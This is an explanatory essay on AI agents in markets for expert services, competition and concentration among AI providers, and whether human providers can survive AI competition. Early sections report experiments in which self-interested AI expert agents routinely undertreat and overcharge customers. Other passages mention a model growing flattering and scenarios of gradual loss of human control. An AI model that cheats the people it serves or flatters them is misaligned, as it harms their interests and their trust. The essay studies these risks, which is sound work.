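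Disclosure worked so well partly because it was always true. The experts did not know that customers might see their choice, so they had no reason to pick an objective to impress them. A real provider could announce that its AI puts customers first and train it to do something else. If customers could not check, every provider would make the same announcement, and customers would learn nothing from it.

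### AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1, a newer model from OpenAI, on both sides of the market. In single-round markets without safeguards, AI customers again hired nobody unless the experts had instructions to maximise the total payoff. Those experts attracted almost all customers with prices too low to make a profit.

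Over 16 rounds, experts cut their prices, and from about the fourth round almost all customers of the self-interested experts were buying. But these experts, like those without a stated objective, kept giving nearly everyone the small treatment and charging for the big one. Customers bought once the price was low enough and did little to punish cheating. The students had reacted more strongly. In markets without competition or liability, 57% of them traded again after a treatment that worked, but only 32% did after undertreatment.

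Private reputation, which lets customers recognise experts, raised the four customers' combined income over the 16 rounds from 103 to 184 when the experts had no stated objective. When the experts maximised their own payoff, it lowered that income from 160 to 55, about half of the 102 the customers would have earned by staying out of the market. So if an AI agent resembles the customers in this simulation, a person who sends it to buy a service cannot assume that it will learn from bad experiences.

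Erlei and Meub compare their results for AI agents with those of Dulleck and colleagues for students. Without safeguards or reputation, the market of AI agents with no stated objective achieved 47% of the possible gains, compared with 13% for the students. It did better partly because lower prices drew in customers. Part of the gap also comes from the set-up, because a student seller gave up 1.6 by taking on a first customer and an AI seller gave up nothing. Under verifiability, the students did better, achieving 34% compared with 9% for the AI agents.

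Customers also concentrated on fewer sellers when the experts were AI. In the market without a stated objective or safeguards, an AI expert with any customers had about three of the four on average, compared with about 1.5 for a student seller. When buyers react almost entirely to price, one seller can get most of the business even in a market with four.

Instructions changed the experts' behaviour far more than reputation did. Experts told to be fair or to maximise the total payoff rarely undertreated customers. The fair ones often overtreated, and those maximising the total payoff lost money in markets without safeguards. A real provider could not run such a loss-making AI for long unless it charged more or someone else covered the loss.

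Repeated dealings can give an expert a new reason to cheat. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a customer whose problem remains after treatment can return to the same expert or search for another. If returning is easier, a dishonest expert can offer a small repair that will fail, because the customer is likely to accept it and then return for the larger one. Providers of AI agents could have the same incentive, because their agents are hard to replace.

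### Human providers as a safeguard

The best evidence in favour of human providers comes from the customers in Erlei's fourth market who learned that every AI was selfish. Without other safeguards, the share who picked a human expert rose from 20% to 53%. These customers had an alternative because some experts did not use the AI. That alternative did little for customers who did not know the AI's objective, since most of them chose the lower prices. Whether human experts can survive that price competition is a separate question.

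When customers could see that some AIs maximised the total payoff, fewer of them chose human experts, whose motives remained hidden. So being human was not what customers valued most. The shift was reasonable because, without safeguards, those AIs treated customers more honestly than the average human expert did.

Xu and colleagues show that when customers cannot recognise honest experts, they can end up worse off as the proportion of honest experts rises. Customers accept recommendations more readily when more experts are honest, which makes cheating more profitable for the dishonest ones. This is a theoretical possibility, not a general rule, but it weakens the idea that a few trustworthy human firms would protect everyone else.

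Delegation is a more immediate problem. A clinic may employ doctors but let an AI choose the treatment and the price. Its patients then depend on the AI's objective, and the doctors are a safeguard only if they can and do decide themselves. Most experts in Erlei's study delegated that decision as soon as they could, although the task was simple enough for them to do unaided.

The participants were also not professionals. They received $3.15 for taking part and a bonus that depended on their choices, and they had no licence to lose and no patient in front of them. Real doctors may be more honest because they have both, or less honest where the sums are larger. The AI experts in the experiments with human participants all ran on one model that is now two years old. Erlei and Meub had no human participants, so their study does not show how people would respond to a newer model.

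Every expert in this market, human or AI, also diagnoses perfectly and can solve every problem. This separates honesty from skill, but people mostly turn to AI because they expect it to be better or cheaper. If an AI could solve a big problem that no human expert could, an honest human could still help by admitting this, but the customer would have to go back to the AI for treatment.

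## Will there go on being several independent AI providers?

When only AI can solve a problem, a customer who is unhappy with one AI provider needs another to turn to. There are several in late 2026, but economists and lawyers disagree about whether that will last. The rivals may also be less independent than they look if they use the same chips, rent from the same cloud companies or have the same investors.

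### Why the market might shrink

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, such as a town's piped water supply, one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several can. Foundation models, which are large models that firms can adapt to many uses, cost a great deal to train but very little to run for each extra question. The firm with the most customers can therefore spread its training costs over more sales and undercut the others.

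Economies of scope also favor concentration, because one firm can produce models for several uses more cheaply than separate firms can. Users supply data that can improve a model, and a better model attracts more users. Newcomers need data, computing power and skilled researchers, all of which are in limited supply.

Another concern is that a large cloud company can favor a model developer it backs by supplying it with computing power, building its model into widely used office software, and offering rival developers worse terms. A dominant developer could also extend its power to the medical or legal products that other firms build on its models. Vipra and Korinek suggest that firms could end up competing "for the entire economy" because these models may become useful in almost every kind of production.

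They made this case in September 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leading developers but still saw a risk that the market would tip, meaning that one firm's lead would start to reinforce itself.

### Why it might not

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, base their argument mainly on fast followers, firms that offer nearly the same quality a few months later. Vipra and Korinek also expected strong competition behind the leaders. The disagreement is largely about how much a slightly older model can restrain the firm that sells the newest one.

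Matching an existing model costs much less than training a new leading one. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. If the best model costs $100 million to train today, a rival could match it in eight months for $50 million. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman, also of Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models was doubling every eight months, which would put the leader's newest model at $200 million by then. On these estimates, a firm that stays eight months behind pays a quarter of what the leader pays, and a firm 16 months behind pays a sixteenth.

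A follower can also save money by using less computing power, because performance improves slowly as computing power increases. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used to train it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, a follower's error would be about 12% higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). That difference may still make the follower's model much less useful if it prevents the model from finishing long tasks that the leader's model can finish.

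The best-known follower is the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported training its V3 model in late 2024 for just over $5 million, and V3 far outperformed GPT-4, which less than two years earlier had cost OpenAI over $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made training so cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's result for about $5 million.

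They also argue that training costs are small relative to the market. They suggest that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train and that running ChatGPT for its users costs about $5 billion, while OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. If these figures described a whole market, and firms shared the customers and running costs between them, the number of firms that could each pay for their own training would be

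(13 − 5) / 1 = 8.

If training cost $4 billion instead, there would be room for only two firms. Eight is also too optimistic, because competition would lower prices and each firm would have to pay for research as well as its final training run. This market still meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, because one firm could serve it for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion. Goldstein and Salib are more convincing if they mean that duplicating the training is affordable. It may stop being affordable if the cost of training a leading model grows faster than the revenue from selling it.

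The feedback from user data looks weaker than it did in 2023. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers are easy to check and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Good problems and realistic practice environments matter more here than a large number of users. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o became excessively flattering. But even a firm that gains little advantage from user data in general can keep each customer through the record its agent holds of them.

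Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Customers also have different tastes, and some pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because each is better at some things.

Even if a few firms gain market power, Goldstein and Salib think governments should probably leave them alone for now. Their argument relies on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's growth theory, in which a firm invests in a better product because it expects high profits until a rival overtakes it. If rivals could copy the product at once, the investment would not be profitable, and if no rival were close, the firm would have little reason to improve its product. Goldstein and Salib suggest that about four leaders with followers a few months behind might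 be close to the best arrangement for innovation.

Customers could lack control even if prices were low and innovation rapid. Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible 2045 in which four AI companies have automated about 6% of the world economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition keeps profit margins at around 1%. None can overcharge, yet Goldstein and Salib describe them as immensely powerful.

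### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, and four equal firms score 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so an AI market split equally among four developers would be well over the threshold.

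Albert Hirschman, who later wrote about exit and voice, devised a version of the index in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Nazi Germany had become the main customer of several small countries in south-eastern Europe. By the late 1930s it bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only a tiny part of Germany's trade. Ending the relationship would have hurt Germany little and Bulgaria much more, and Hirschman saw this difference as a source of political power. Orris Herfindahl used a similar index in a 1950 thesis on the American steel industry.

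An AI customer can use the index as Hirschman did, to measure its own dependence, and can also calculate it for upstream suppliers. Suppose the percentages above are the shares of one hospital's AI spending, and the three largest providers all rent computers from the same cloud company, while the fourth uses another. The index by cloud company is then 90² + 10² = 8,200, because 90% of the hospital's spending goes to providers that depend on the same cloud company.

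### From chips to applications

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Google is the main exception among the big buyers. It holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of that to TPUs, chips that Google designs itself.

Google's chips, called TPUs, are also becoming an alternative for other firms. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that the total computing power of TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that within two days in October, OpenAI announced plans to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing about $400 billion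 of computing commitments tied to them. Buying TPUs would be a notable change for OpenAI, which mostly uses Nvidia chips and reportedly rents most of its computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Competing chip designers can depend on the same manufacturer, though. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A halt in production at TSMC would cut off new supplies of both companies' chips.

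Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure. Those two shares alone would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 1,800. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

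Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their main argument. They accept that both markets look considerably more concentrated than the market for models, and that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains from competition among developers. A 2025 paper by Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes how large technology companies are expanding along the AI supply chain.

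Competition among the models themselves is much closer. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the index's top two models. Three years after Vipra and Korinek's warning, the market has not tipped. However, these scores measure quality, and models of nearly equal quality can have very unequal sales.

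Applications are the easiest layer to enter, as the roughly 30 providers of radiology platforms suggest. But model developers also sell applications, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both write software. A small firm that sells a coding tool built on either company's model buys its most important input from a competitor. Vipra and Korinek were worried about this kind of downward integration.

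### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter more than their market share suggests because they limit what leading providers can charge, even to customers who never use an open-weight model. Closed models are available only through a provider's service, and researchers usually measure in months how far open-weight models lag behind them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

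| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo (best American model) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
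| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |

The four-month average comes from Epoch AI, which found a gap of 8 points on its index. At that rate, the 3 points between Gemini 4 Argon and the two October leaders amount to about six weeks.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models from the spring. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on the earlier GLM-5.2 and found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for older models, so the gap may have been shrinking. It is hard to tell whether it has widened again since, because the two organisations tested different models in different ways.

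For many customers, using a model a few months behind the best hardly matters. A hospital that uses AI to summarise letters could fall back on last summer's best model and barely notice. The lag matters more to a bank defending its network, because an attacker may have a better model than the one the bank falls back on. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3, one possible fallback, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying repairs that had not yet reached users.

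Open-weight models are not always much cheaper. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charged half as much for the model as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi scored 55 that October, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. How far it lags therefore depends partly on which tests are used.

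Followers also need enough computers to serve their customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that when Moonshot introduced an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscribers within three days. Publishing the weights helps by letting other companies run the model themselves, but many of those companies rent computers from the same large clouds.

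A customer who has downloaded a model still depends on its developer for the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included full information about the training data. A company with the weights can use and adapt the model indefinitely, but without that information it cannot rebuild the model or train a successor in the same way. Mozilla, which promotes open software, also reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The short lag exists because a few companies choose to publish their models and governments let them.

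### Shared money and shared computers

In Vipra and Korinek's 2023 list of large technology companies that had invested in AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic had no investor in common. OpenAI had Microsoft, while Anthropic had Alphabet, Salesforce and Zoom. By early 2026, the two rivals shared three such investors, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments in Anthropic in November 2025. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic since 2023, joined OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026, as did Nvidia. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an investor in Anthropic, and Google supplies Anthropic with chips while selling a rival model.

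An investor with equal stakes in two rivals gains little when a customer moves from one to the other, so it might prefer that they not compete too hard. Goldstein and Salib are less worried, because none of these investors owns OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and Microsoft and OpenAI have quarrelled as often as they have cooperated. Having several backers also makes a developer less dependent on any one of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic now depend on many of the same companies.

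Microsoft, Amazon and Google get back some of the money they invest in OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission found in a 2025 report that the two developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia.

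Customers saw what it is like to lose several providers together on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Such failures are common, but it is unusual for all three to happen at once, as Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that day. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collects the companies' explanations:

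- OpenAI reported a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and that it fixed at about 8:17. A second period of errors followed later.
- Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, which ended by 9:16.
- SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Some of its services had problems for about three and a half hours.

No public information confirms a common cause, but a calculation shows why people suspected one. If each service had problems 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would have problems at once for 0.01³, or one millionth, of the time, which is about 32 seconds a year. An overlap of just ten minutes would equal the total expected by chance over 19 years. The 1% figure is illustrative, but the result suggests that the failures of large AI services are not fully independent.

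Services can fail at the same time without sharing a machine. All three are probably busiest when Americans start work, and people who cannot open one chatbot try the next, which may then become overloaded. A provider that would be a good fallback for one customer may be useless if everyone needs it on the same morning. The outages may also have been connected more directly. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports the company's apology to its "impacted compute partners". SpaceXAI evidently supplies computing power to other companies, so a failure in Memphis can disrupt services unrelated to Grok.

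*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Gemini users also reported problems that morning, and that many businesses keep several AI providers so that they can switch during an outage. The interruption lasted only hours and did not affect every user. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept working, as could one whose staff still knew how to do the job without AI.

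Independence also has a side that no list of suppliers reveals, since models from unconnected firms can make the same mistakes.

### Models that firms keep for themselves

The comparisons so far cover only models that customers can use now or will be able to use soon. Raschka notes that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The companies' best internal models could therefore differ widely even though the models on sale are nearly tied.

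Suppose a firm trains a model worth 100 a year to each customer, and a rival already sells one worth 95 at cost. If switching is free, the firm can charge at most 5 above cost, so with a million customers it would earn up to 5 million a year. Suppose also that the firm could earn 8 million a year by using the model only in its own business, perhaps to design drugs or to develop its next model, and that it would lose this advantage if competitors could rent the model too. The firm would then earn more by keeping the model to itself than by selling access to it.

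Stronger competition makes this choice more attractive. If the rival's model improves from 95 to 98, the firm can earn only 2 million from selling. Fast followers protect customers from high prices, but they also reduce what a firm can earn by selling those customers its best model. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, where sellers of AI earn a 1% profit margin, a firm whose AI could run a profitable drug company would have an obvious reason to start one.

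Several things work against withholding. If followers are only months behind, the advantage of keeping a model private disappears about as fast as the advantage of selling access to it. Developers must pay for enormous amounts of computing power, and selling access brings in money now. Customers also know their own problems and find uses that a developer would not think of. Probably no AI company could run hospitals, law firms and farms well enough to replace the income from serving them all, at least while its models still need people who know those businesses.

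Firms may also limit the release of a model for reasons other than profit. A model that can find security flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations partly for that reason. A public model also helps competitors, because they can train on its answers. Vipra and Korinek mention that some early open models, such as Alpaca, learned this way from closed ones. If leaders released less, followers would lose some of this help and might fall further behind.

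Releasing a model only to chosen partners, or to them first, is a milder form of withholding it. Mantell and Stewart report that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to everyone else on 13 October. A 13-day head start is unlikely to make much difference in radiology, but it might in finance or network security. Some organisations are left out of the chosen group, as Britain's AI Security Institute was with Mythos 5.1.

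Longer delays before release could matter a great deal if a firm's private model speeds up research on its successor. The firm's lead would then grow without users or their data, and competitors who caught up with its public model would still be falling behind the private one. Customers might continue to see four or five companies selling excellent AI at low prices. But a software business could buy from any of them and still lose its market to a provider that writes competing software with its private model.

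## Can human providers stay in business against AI?

Human providers could protect customers from a failure or a price rise that affected every AI provider at once. To be available when that happens, they need enough paying customers in ordinary times, and competition from AI may leave them too few.

Suppose an AI provider translates a set of contracts for $20, and a human translator needs ten hours to do the job equally well. Customers who care only about the result will pay the translator no more than $20, which is

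20 / 10 = $2 an hour.

Hardly anyone in a rich country could live on that. To earn $30 an hour, the translator has to charge $300, so customers must be willing to pay $280 more for a human translator.

This limit depends on the price customers pay for AI, not on the cost of running it. If there were only one AI provider and it charged $200, the translator could charge $20 an hour. If a second AI provider brought the price down to $20, customers would save money, but the translator would go out of business. So competition among AI providers protects customers from any single provider, but it can also drive out the human providers they could use instead of AI.

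While human translators offer to do a job for $300, AI providers cannot charge much more than that. Once the translators have left the business, that limit is gone. High prices might tempt people to train as translators again, but training takes years, and an AI provider could cut its price as soon as they started work.

### Why refusing to use AI is costly

*Gradual disempowerment* is the idea that people could lose their influence over society through many ordinary decisions to replace human work with AI, without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, largely because they need people to function.

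American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms have to make things people want, and people can afford to buy them because firms need their work. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and the people who used to spend them have less influence.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would not face that risk.

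The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that badly harmed its believers tended to disappear along with their communities. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without that limit.

A firm that insists on close human oversight is slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, and a country that forgoes AI risks falling behind in wealth and weapons. Even the expectation of AI can reduce the supply of human providers. A student who thinks AI will soon translate contracts has little reason to study translation, and an agency that expects the same has little reason to train translators. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it could leave customers without human translators before AI can fully replace them.

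People also cannot simply rely on the state to protect them from the market. A government that taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income has less need for its citizens' work and taxes, while they depend on it more.

In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described an extreme outcome they called a production web. Companies automate their own operations to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those respond faster too. A parts maker whose human staff take two days to send a quotation loses the order to one that replies in a second. Eventually mines, power stations, factories and transport firms supply one another in a closed loop and no longer need people as workers or customers. In 2024 Critch put the chance of human extinction through a gradual handover to AI, separately from other dangers of AI, at 50%, which is a personal judgement and not the result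 of a model. The point about speed is more useful here, because human providers cannot make up for being slow by charging less. A translator willing to work for $2 an hour still loses the job if the buyer's software needs the contract translated in ten seconds.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "erosion of control" similar to the drift into dependence in the passage that Joy quoted, but explains more of its causes. Once AI sets the pace of business, managers need more AI just to keep up, and armies cannot give up AI without becoming weaker than their enemies.

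These arguments about incentives give little indication of how fast the incentives work. They also depend on firms doing better when they delegate more, which isn't always the case. In 2025 the payments company Klarna resumed hiring people for customer service after its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. But this helps human providers only in work that AI does worse, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

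### Work that AI is too busy to do

AI might be better than people at everything and still leave them plenty to do, as long as computing power is scarce. Economists' standard argument for why a superior competitor won't take all the work is comparative advantage. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because she would have to give up an hour of surgery for each hour of typing.

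In the translation example, suppose the computing power needed for the contracts could earn $400 in drug research instead. Nobody will use it to translate them for less than $400, so the translator can charge up to $40 an hour. Moonshot faced this kind of scarcity in July 2026, when it ran out of capacity and had to turn away new subscribers. But as firms build more computers, they run out of the most lucrative tasks and take on less lucrative ones, until translating contracts at $20 becomes worthwhile.

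Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where this leads in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power. The amount of some kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the computing power, and α is the computing power it takes to match one unit of labour. If a unit of computing power is worth A, nobody will pay a person more than A × α for that unit of labour. The translator's $2 an hour is an example of this limit.

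Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and judging court cases, can stay at the same level without holding growth back. Since the number of people is limited, computers must eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. People can work alongside them, but their pay will only match the cost of the computing power their labour saves. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but its pay has the same upper limit, because automation would be cheaper than paying people more.

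Comparative advantage doesn't protect human providers indefinitely. In the textbook example of trade between two countries, each specialises. But if one country is far larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, and computing power is comparable to the larger country. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform 10²¹ operations a second. A human brain may perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so by this measure the computers matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. In the long run, capacity might reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at the higher figure come to 8 × 10²⁷, a negligible fraction of that, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. The figure of 10⁵⁴ is speculative, but labour's share would fall this way as long as computing power kept growing. If shortages of electricity or chips stopped that growth, people could charge more for longer.

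The work left entirely to people is also the work customers could most easily do without. For example, a town could have excellent human potters and still depend on AI for its electricity.

How suddenly human firms lose their business depends on what holds AI back. If the obstacle is computing power, automation proceeds gradually and people move from one task to another. If nobody has yet worked out how to automate a skill, pay for it may stay high until somebody does and then drop at once, and customers would get little warning that the human firms they relied on were about to close.

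### Would people be worse off?

People can earn little relative to AI without being poor. If AI makes nearly everything cheaper, $2 could buy more than an hour's wages buy today. A translator would struggle mainly during the transition, when AI has lowered the price of translation but not of food and rent.

Restrepo shows that workers as a group should earn at least as much as before AGI. If a small but representative group of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before. In a competitive economy that uses its resources efficiently, moving them cannot raise total output, so their work outside the zone must have been worth at least as much. Individual workers can still lose, and the proof assumes that skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. A real zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete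 with data centres for them.

That assumption matters for the dispute over whether gradual disempowerment is an existential risk. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food or housing because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would rise even if land is scarce, but this would help landowners more than tenants.

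Some critics accept that AI will do most of the work but not that people would permanently lose control. The conditions that Sienicki and Sienicki set for delegation, such as keeping decision rights, do not require people to do the work themselves. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote and in many countries have considerable political influence. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. These examples show that people can have power without anyone needing their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens' wages.

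Owning shares in AI companies is another possible protection, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example also supports the critics, because most of those families lost influence but kept their lives and even their comforts. The disagreement is partly over words, since Kulveit and colleagues would call it an enormous loss if humanity could never again direct its own future, however well people lived.

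Customers lose a good deal of control once no human provider can do what they need, whether or not humanity survives the change. The critics' argument against the change being permanent still matters to them, because institutions that could restore human providers would make the loss temporary.

### Customers who want a person

People who object to a machine doing the job may pay the translator's extra $280, or its equivalent in other work. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a 2025 survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants considered each occupation on their list twice, first with AI as it was at the time and then with an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. They supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.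 The abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) gives a total of 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one job.

Most resistance to AI disappears if it is good enough. However, about 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and athletes, drew strong moral objections no matter how well AI could do them, according to Search Engine Journal. Therapists are also in this group. Restrepo doubts that such objections would last, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI as skilled as the world's best were available at any hour. Friis and Riley's participants still objected when they imagined something close to this.

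But the survey's respondents could object to automation without paying for a human provider. Someone who thinks it wrong to automate therapy may still talk to a chatbot at midnight because it is free and no therapist is available. The survey measures what people think society should permit, which matters for legislation, but it doesn't establish how many would pay more for a person or how much more.

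Human providers can survive by serving a minority of customers, as makers of handmade furniture do, but they would then be a poor fallback for everyone else. If 20 of every 1,000 customers pay for a human translator, the market supports roughly enough translators for those 20. If AI stops working, the other 980 will want translators too. The occupations that people want to keep human, such as the priesthood, are also of limited help in such an emergency. A bank whose AI has failed needs someone who can run its payments, and a preference for human priests does not keep payments staff employed.

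### Professions that the law protects

A licence can keep human providers in business even if no customer prefers them. If only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug, an AI that would do it for a dollar can't compete, and the doctor's fee can stay far above the cost of the computing power.

American states have begun to regulate AI in health care in opposite ways. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Utah's decision suggests how protections for human providers could weaken. As AI becomes able to do the work more cheaply, the doctors' monopoly costs patients more, and the case for an exception grows stronger, especially where there are too few doctors.

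Customers can also avoid a licensed profession's monopoly without any change in the law. Licensing rules mostly govern who may sell a service, and someone who asks a general chatbot about a rash or a lease is not clearly buying medical or legal services. A profession could therefore keep its exclusive rights and still lose much of its business. Even where a licensed professional must sign a prescription, an AI could work out what to prescribe.

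### Jobs since ChatGPT

US employment figures do not yet show a collapse in human work. Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026) puts unemployment at 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs. But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall in the rate to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over a year.

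The evidence is more worrying for people starting out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees through the records of the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI. In less exposed occupations it rose by about 10% for the same age group. If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment would have reached 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89, and

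0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so it was 19% below that level. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, counting all ages, still grew by about 4%.

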